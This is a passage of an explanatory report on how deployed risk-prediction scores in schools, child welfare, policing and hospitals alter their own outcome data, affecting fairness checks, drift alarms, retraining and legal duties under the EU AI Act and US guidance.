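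Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, deal with this by calculating the score each patient would have had under every version of the model, then comparing treated and untreated patients with similar sets of scores. Updating can even help, because similar patients then get different treatment at different times. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets treatment while the cut-off is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.

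The method has two main requirements. Expected outcomes must change smoothly with the scores, apart from any jump at the cut-off that treatment causes. Researchers must also be able to recalculate the old scores, so an agency would have to keep every version of its model and the data that went into it.

The evidence so far comes from simulations of heart-disease prevention with 3,000 patients. In one of them, the clinic adjusted its cut-off every 100 patients to refer 30% of patients to a prevention programme. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final cut-off (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. The method was less precise when the model itself changed. After repeated recalibration, it estimated an effect of 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5), while the true effect was 9.0.

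Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend updating rarely, and only after an initial period without changes. Their method fails if staff can alter the inputs to move someone across the cut-off, and it needs more patients than a trial would. Like the Wisconsin study, it covers only people near the cut-off, but it does estimate their untreated risk. An agency could therefore use it to check the score's calibration there.

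### Fairness measures that change in use

Many agencies and auditors test whether a score is equally accurate for different groups. If one group gets more help than another, the test can make the score look unfair when the difference in accuracy comes from the help.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are both identical to the one in the worked example, but the agency helps the flagged people in only one of them. Measured precision is 20% and sensitivity 50% in the helped group, against 40% and 67% in the other. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the score had flagged, is 17% in the helped group and 14% in the other. An auditor would conclude that the score works worse for the helped group, although it predicts untreated risk equally well in both.

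*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a score that passed its fairness test in training can fail it after deployment, even if the population stays the same. For people with given features, the observed outcome rate is (1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁, where π is the share whom the agency treats and μ₀ and μ₁ are the rates without and with treatment. Introducing a score is meant to change π. If it changes π differently in two groups, measures that depend on observed outcomes will diverge between them.

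In one example, lenders approve 30% of loan applications from people with low incomes. Of these applicants, 81% become homeowners if they get a loan and 30% do if they don't. A score that uses only income predicts that they won't buy a home, and it is right about 55% of the time for both men and women. If lenders respond by raising approvals to 80% for low-income applicants of one sex, the prediction will be right only 29% of the time for that sex. More applicants then own homes, but the score no longer meets the fairness standard it met in training.

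Adjusting a score to equalise recorded error rates across groups can make it less fair. Coston and colleagues simulated two groups with the same untreated risk, in which 71% of one group and 40% of the other received an effective treatment. Before any correction, people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment had an average score of 0.50 in both groups. After a standard fairness correction, their average fell to 0.42 in the group that had received more treatment and 0.36 in the other, so the group that had received less treatment appeared to need it less.

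Mishler and Dalmasso recommend fairness measures based on the outcomes people would have without help. These measures stay the same when only the agency's decisions change. An agency can calculate them only if it has a randomly chosen group that received no help or relies on assumptions such as exchangeability. Demographic parity, which requires a score to flag the same share of each group, also stays the same because it ignores outcomes, so it can't show whether the score flags the right people.

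### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

All these corrections matter only if acting on the score changes the recorded outcomes. An agency can check this before it deploys a model by using the test that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose, which assigns predictions at random. If the outcome rates are 30% and 25%, their formula gives

N = 3.84 × (1.10 − 0.3025)/0.005 ≈ 613 people per group.

A trial of that size has only about a 50% chance of detecting a real difference, as does the smaller dropout trial in the earlier calculation with this formula. An agency would need about 1,250 people per group for the usual 80% chance, and about 1,670 for a 90% chance.

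With any given number of people, the test can't reliably detect effects below a certain size. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these ranges "regions of indistinguishability". A district with 1,000 pupils in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% only if the fall is at least about 5.6 percentage points. Many useful school programmes have smaller effects. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an agency can't afford a large enough test, or can't run one ethically, the agency may be wrong to deploy the model unless it can settle the question another way.

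Their one test on real data used a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found an effect among men (p = 0.014) but not among women (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. Placing an item on a page is also very different from making a prediction about a child or a pupil. The example mainly shows how quickly the required sample size grows when the outcome is rare and the effect is small.

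The test has two limitations that matter for public agencies. It compares overall rates, so it would show no effect if a prediction helped half the people and harmed the other half equally. It also assumes reliable records, so a detection effect would look like a change in outcomes.

### Whether it is right to withhold help

An agency that believes a child is in danger or a pupil is about to drop out has a duty to act, and getting better statistics for later cases seems a poor reason not to. In the worked example, withholding help from 100 flagged people would cause about 20 additional bad outcomes. Withholding it from 20 people would cause about four, but the 95% interval for the untreated risk would run from roughly 19% to 61%, which is too wide to be of much use.

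The objection is strongest when there is good evidence that the intervention helps, but often there is little. The Wisconsin study couldn't establish that a high-risk label helped pupils graduate, and an investigation can frighten a family as well as protect a child. An experiment that withheld the intervention in Pasco County would have meant fewer visits from deputies for people on the list.

Scarcity weakens the objection further. If an agency has 100 places for 200 flagged people, 100 of them will go without however it allocates the places, and a lottery only changes who they are. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a lottery respects the claim of everyone who needs a scarce good by giving each of them a chance. The university's review board classed the Michigan trial, which randomised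 an existing service, as quality improvement and did not require patients' consent.

An even lottery still seems wrong if some people need help much more than others. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) proposes giving people with greater need a better chance. The sample needed to estimate the average effect is roughly proportional to the average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p), where p is a person's chance of getting help, if outcomes vary about equally with and without help. This average is 4 when everyone has a 50% chance. If half of the people have a 75% chance and the other half a 25% chance, it is 5.33, so the trial needs a third more people. With chances of 90% and 10%, the trial needs nearly three times as many people as it would if everyone had a 50% chance.

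Welle works for Allegheny County's human services department, and the two researchers tested their designs on the county's records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. The designs could often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with less than twice the sample of an ordinary trial. The researchers used real people and their risks, but had to invent the programmes' effects.

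Many services have a waiting list and no single moment when they could hold a lottery. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising which priority queue each person joins, with better odds of a high-priority queue for people at greater risk. Staff then serve the queues in the normal order. The analysis treats people as having received the same help whether they wait a week or a year for housing, provided they get it before the study ends, which is hard to accept when the outcome is homelessness.

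Another compromise is to randomise only near the cut-off. In the tie-breaker design that Owen and Varian (2018) study in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, everyone above an upper line gets help, nobody below a lower line does, and a lottery decides for those in between, the people the agency is least sure about. This gives more precise estimates than a regression discontinuity, whose estimates have very high variance according to *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021). *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) explains that a wider band yields more information but less immediate benefit. Because everyone at the top of the scale gets help, the lottery can't be used to check the score's highest predictions.

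Agencies can also withhold the score without restricting the service, as the Colorado trial did. This is much easier to defend than telling staff to ignore a child they believe is in danger. It directly measures whether using the score improves outcomes, but not the untreated risk.

If the Colorado score prevented injuries, some children in the control group were harmed in ways it might have prevented. The county didn't know that when the trial began and wouldn't have learned it without the trial. A second county repeating the trial would start with some evidence of benefit, but the first result is uncertain enough to justify another trial. After several trials with similar results, withholding even the score would be hard to defend.

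## Monitoring and retraining a score that changes its own data

Agencies often monitor deployed models with a drift alarm, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes and warns staff when they diverge. A common version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up the differences case by case and alerts staff when the total passes a limit. Suppose a school score gives each flagged pupil a 30% risk of dropping out. The differences roughly cancel if 30% drop out, but if only 20% do, the total grows by an average of 0.10 per pupil and soon triggers the alarm.

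Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift caused by outside changes, such as an ageing population, from drift caused by the model's own use. A standard alarm reacts the same way to both. Four invented cases, each with a score of 0.30, illustrate this.

| What happened to the flagged pupils | Dropout without help | Dropout on record | Alarm | Error in the score as an estimate of untreated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
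| Help averts a third of dropouts | 30% | 20% | Sounds | None |
| Diplomas became easier and help does nothing | 20% | 20% | Sounds | 10 points too high |
| Pupils' prospects worsened and help averts a third of dropouts | 45% | 30% | Silent | 15 points too low |
| Help does nothing | 30% | 30% | Silent | None |

When the score is accurate, comparing predicted and actual dropout rates triggers an alarm if the programme works, because fewer pupils drop out than predicted, but not if the programme has no effect. The most dangerous case is when the score badly underestimates how many pupils need help, but the help brings the dropout rate down to the predicted figure, so nobody has a reason to check the score.

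### Alarms that allow for the intervention

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a hospital that scores patients on their risk of unplanned readmission and gives some of them a follow-up appointment. Partway through, the researchers raised the patients' true risks and timed how long different alarms took to detect the change. An alarm that did not account for the appointments was the fastest when risk rose for all patients, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fast in the first case partly because the appointments had lowered the score's measured precision before the risks rose.

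The researchers also tested six procedures that adjust for the appointments. Tracking overall precision is easy to explain, but the most sensitive procedures tested for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. They worked about as well on ordinary records as on records from patients randomly assigned to receive an appointment or not. With ordinary records, however, they rely on exchangeability, so unrecorded reasons for treating a patient could bias their results. Their alarms are also harder to interpret, because an alarm could mean that the model has deteriorated or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

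A simpler method is to monitor only people who received no intervention. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can work even if staff choose the sickest patients for treatment, as long as they keep choosing in the same way. Suppose the outcome rate among untreated patients with a score of 0.30 has always been 25%, because doctors notice and treat the worst cases. A fall to 20% still signals a change. But if doctors start to rely more on the score, the mix of untreated patients changes and the comparison becomes misleading.

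Heavy reliance on a score can also hide its failure. In one of the 2022 simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risks changed most among those patients, the alarm came much later, because almost none of them remained in the untreated data.

Even an alarm that works well can't identify the cause of a change. The same researchers applied their method to a score for nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. The alarm sounded in late 2020 and suggested the change had begun in May. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. Any of these could have caused the change.

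### Retraining in circles

Suppose the district responds to its alarm by retraining the model. As in the earlier example, the new score of 0.20 falls below the cut-off of 0.25, so the next similar pupils get no help, and 30% of them drop out. The next model, trained on those pupils, gives similar pupils a score of 0.30, so the help resumes and the cycle starts again. Each model predicts the previous year's dropout rate, which is 10 points off for the pupils it scores. With 1,000 such pupils a year, 500 drop out every two years, compared with 400 if the district had kept the original model.

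Training on more years of data slows the cycle but does not end it. Wisconsin trained its eighth-grade model on five cohorts, the most recent of which was in eighth grade five years earlier. With that schedule and the invented figures above, help would continue for seven years, until three of the five training cohorts had received it, and then stop for seven years. An evaluation covering four or five cohorts could easily miss the cycle.

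Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse naive updating, their term for fitting each new model to data gathered under the last one. They assume that the fit is perfect and that a higher score brings more intervention. Under these assumptions, the scores swing above and below a single balance point from one model to the next. The swings can die out if the intervention changes gradually with the score, but if it changes steeply, the scores end up alternating between two values.

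The earlier example in which pupils get help in proportion to their score is a gentle case. A score of p leads to a dropout rate of 0.30 − p/3, so successive models give scores of

0.300, 0.200, 0.233, 0.222, 0.226, ...

and approach the stable score of 0.225. If each extra point of score lowered dropout by more than a point, the swings would not die out. A cut-off is an extreme case, since moving a pupil from 0.249 to 0.250 changes the dropout rate by 10 points.

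The 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues that introduced performative prediction gives a more general condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is the most that the data shift per unit of change in the model's parameters, γ measures how sharply the expected error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2 in the school example, so ε must be less than 1. It is 1/3, and each round of retraining removes two thirds of the remaining distance to the stable score.

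A score that converges isn't necessarily useful. The stable score of 0.225 led to more dropouts than the original score of 0.30, and it can also rank pupils in the wrong order. Suppose a second group of pupils has a 24% risk that the help doesn't change. After retraining, this group scores 0.24 and the first group about 0.225, so the school gives slightly more help to the pupils who don't benefit from it, even though the first group would have the higher dropout rate without help, at 30%. More generally, Liley and colleagues point out that naive updating doesn't usually find the best use of a limited budget, even when it converges.

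A better model can also appear to perform worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a 40% risk of a bad outcome and the others have a 5% risk. The agency can help the 200 people its model flags, and help halves anyone's risk. An old model flags 100 of the high-risk people and 100 of the others. It correctly predicts an average risk of 22.5% without help, but after help only about 11% have the bad outcome. A new model flags all 200 high-risk people and correctly predicts 40%, but after help only 20% have the bad outcome. The gap between prediction and outcome grows from 11 points to 20, so an agency that judged the models by this gap would keep the old one, even though the new one reduces the number of bad outcomes among all 1,000 people from about 98 to 80.

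### A national score with earlier versions already in use

Scotland's SPARRA score is a large-scale public example. According to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Public Health Scotland calculates it from national health records. It estimates, on a scale from 1 to 99, a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors and other primary-care staff can use such predictions to offer help before a crisis.

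*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* introduced the fourth version of Scotland's nationwide admission risk score, built from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Scotland had already deployed earlier versions, so some of those records may reflect care that an earlier score prompted. Liley and colleagues describe how such records could mislead a new model. If doctors learn from a score that a drug raises the risk of admission, they may take patients off it. A model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions would then underestimate the drug's danger.

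The fourth version performed steadily over three years. Performance can stay steady despite feedback, however, because two changes can cancel each other out, as in the third case in the table of alarms. The paper that introduced the fourth version also describes safely updating deployed scores as a wider problem.

### When retraining confirms a mistake

Detection effects can make a model's wrong scores match the recorded data, so that retraining doesn't correct them. Suppose 10% of children come to harm in each of two groups of families. The agency investigates any group with a score of at least 5%. Its records capture 80% of the harm in a group it investigates and 20% in a group it doesn't. An old enforcement campaign has left the first group with a score of 6% and the second with 2%. The next year's records show harm to 8% of children in the first group and 2% in the second. Retraining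 sets the scores to 8% and 2%, which will match the records every year from then on.

The drift alarm therefore does not go off, although the two groups are in equal danger. If the campaign had targeted the second group, the scores would be reversed and just as stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a system can have more than one stable model. Here, as in the urn model of police patrols, the one the agency ends up with depends on earlier events.

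Retraining can also entrench harm that the score caused. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Suppose that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of an equal number with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The hospital then stops giving it to patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls to 20%. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. A retrained model will predict 20% survival for these patients, which makes treating them look even more futile.

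The paper proves that good accuracy on past data does not prevent this. The scenario is fairly realistic, because doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar loop with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death, doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died, so the false prediction became a true label for the next model. As the researchers repeatedly updated the model, it predicted death for more and more patients who would otherwise have survived. Its AUC hardly changed, because it still ranked patients in much the same order while the predicted risks gradually rose.

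Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on 1996 and 1997 data and never updated, but with feedback the old model did better. The damage from feedback was smaller when doctors were sceptical of the predictions.

The follow-up study *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined which choices make the problem worse. When false alarms were common, complex neural networks deteriorated faster than simple regressions because the networks could fit the corrupted labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra damage if the training data kept all the old records, but much more if a sliding window dropped them, because corrupted labels soon made up a larger share of the data. Wisconsin used a sliding window of five cohorts, although nobody has shown that the state's labels were corrupted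 in this way.

These simulations mostly assume the worst case, in which staff follow every false alarm and every one changes the outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, made a more realistic estimate using CHARTwatch, a warning system for deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act after alerts they agreed with.

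The figures best matched a simulation in which an alert has a 10% chance of preventing the bad outcome in a patient who would otherwise have had it. In that simulation, retraining once changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes accumulated over repeated updates. If a score has a modest effect on outcomes, retraining it once may therefore be fairly safe, but retraining it on a fixed schedule for many years may not be.

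HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues based on 130,000 critical-care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the main practical lesson is that hospitals need to track which patients the predictions affected.

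### What an agency should record

Many of the evaluations in schools, child welfare and policing had problems because the agency had not kept a basic record of this kind. The table lists a workable minimum to record.

| Item | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score, date and model version | Changes in results that come from a new model or cut-off | Storing old models and their input data |
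| Whether and when staff saw the score | Decisions that the score could not have influenced | Reliable software logs |
| Action taken, with its date | Flagged people who got no help, and outcomes that help may have changed | Staff time on every case |
| Outcome, and who recorded it | Detection effects and labels that are the agency's own decisions | An extra field and some training |
| Small, continuing random holdout | Risk without the intervention or without the score | Benefits lost by the people left out |
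| An outcome the agency does not produce | Real changes in harm, as distinct from changes in recording | Data-sharing agreements, privacy safeguards and delay |
| Regular check on staff response | Fading use or growing reliance | An analyst's time |

The first four items cost the least, and they would have settled questions that are still open, such as whether Wisconsin's high-risk pupils ever got extra help.

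An agency that notes who recorded each outcome can discount the cases its own patrols or investigations uncovered. For an arrest or a removal to foster care, the record should also show whether the person who made the decision had seen the score.

Liley and colleagues recommend a holdout group of people for whom the agency never calculates the score. The agency can use this group's outcomes to see how people fare under its ordinary practice, and to train the next model on data that no score has influenced. People in the group may still receive the intervention, so the agency would have to withhold it to learn their untreated risk.

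Such a holdout can be small if it runs for long enough. Suppose a district flags 1,000 pupils a year and leaves a random 50 of them without extra help that would lower their dropout rate from 30% to 20%. The holdout then leads to about five additional dropouts a year. With outcomes from two years' holdouts, the 95% interval for untreated risk runs from about 21% to 39%, which just excludes the 20% seen among the helped pupils. With five years' holdouts, it runs from about 24% to 36%. By comparison, each year without help in the retraining cycle described above leads to 100 additional dropouts.

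An agency that randomly withholds investigations still needs an independent outcome. In the example of the two groups of families, withholding investigations would show that both groups have a recorded harm rate of 2% when left alone. But the agency's records would also show harm in 8% of the investigated families, so investigations would appear to quadruple the rate of harm. Hospital records of injuries could correct that impression, but serious injuries are so rare that a small county might wait years for a clear answer.

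Staff responses to a score need checking because people change how they use it. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper cites research on a sepsis warning system in which clinicians' willingness to engage with alerts depended on their earlier experience of them. Those experiences can easily be bad. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The simplest check is a monthly plot of the share of people at each score for whom staff took action. If the lines for high and low scores converge, staff may have stopped using the score. If staff act on almost every high score and no low ones, they may have stopped questioning it, and the records will soon contain almost no untreated high-risk cases. Both patterns can have other causes, so someone also has to talk to the staff.

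### When to retrain and when to stop

An agency that retrains its model should train it to estimate the risk without the intervention, using data on who received it. In the school example, a model trained with data on which pupils got help can learn that 20% of helped pupils and 30% of similar unhelped pupils drop out. It will then estimate the next flagged pupils' untreated risk at 0.30, so the school will continue to provide help. With a strict cut-off, the only similar unhelped pupils are those in the holdout, which is the strongest practical reason for keeping one.

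Leaving out the affected cases is easier but can create a new bias. In the 2022 simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping everyone the model had flagged limited the damage better than more sophisticated methods, which often failed to identify the labels the model had corrupted. But the agency then has no recent data on the people it most needs to understand. Colacci and colleagues dropped only patients who had an alert and no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. The remaining data may still produce a useful ranking, but they make deterioration look certain after an alert, because every remaining patient with an alert had the bad outcome.

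Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score in use alongside the new one. In the school example, the score of 0.30 would still trigger the first round of help, and the new score of 0.20 would estimate the risk that remained afterwards. This avoids misreading the new score as untreated risk. However, each update adds another round of intervention, which few agencies could afford for long.

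Retraining also interferes with the alarm. In a simulation with a large change in risk, Feng and colleagues found that continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. When the change was small, retraining often repaired the model before the alarm sounded. This helps if the data are sound, but if a programme or a change in recording caused the shift, the model will have learned the error without the agency noticing. Feng and colleagues advise keeping the data used for retraining separate from the data used for monitoring. In their nausea example, they used 40% for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Splitting the data this way would be harder for a small agency, since it leaves less for both the model and the alarm.

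An agency would therefore do well to set its rules before launch. It could require staff to look for a cause before retraining, test every new model on the holdout, and avoid changing the model and the cut-off at the same time. Adam and colleagues suggest simulating several rounds of updates before choosing a model or a threshold. In their intensive-care data, the threshold that looked best at first had a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% performed slightly worse at first but better over most of the following two decades.

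A stopping rule should depend on benefit as well as accuracy. For example, the agency could decide in advance that the score must prevent at least 10 bad outcomes a year to be worth its cost, and withdraw it if the 95% interval from the holdout rules out a benefit that large. A statistically insignificant result would not be enough to justify withdrawal, because a small holdout can miss a useful effect. The agency could also start by withdrawing the score from a randomly chosen half of its offices, which would preserve the comparison that Wisconsin lost.

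### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after deployment. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

This leaves two gaps. It is unclear whether a system that people retrain by hand, as Wisconsin's staff did every year, "continues to learn" in the Act's sense, although it creates the same feedback loop. The clause also concerns biased outputs, whereas in the school example the original score was accurate and the problem arose because the help worked. Other parts of the Act partly fill these gaps by requiring logs and monitoring throughout a high-risk system's life. They do not require a holdout or an independent outcome, so an agency might try to comply with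 an ordinary drift alarm.

The Act's original timetable applied most of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 start, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, policing and public benefits.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and it generally does not cover forecasts about places. A score that combines profiling with other evidence may also fall outside the ban, but the Act then treats it as high-risk. Whether the ban covers a list like Chicago's would therefore depend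 on how much human judgement and other evidence went into it.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum that sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them for harmful effects, train the staff who use them and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, though senior officials can grant waivers.

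These rules bind only federal agencies. The American school systems, child-welfare offices and police departments whose scores researchers have studied most closely belong to states, counties and cities, so the memorandum does not require them to check whether a score has changed its own data.
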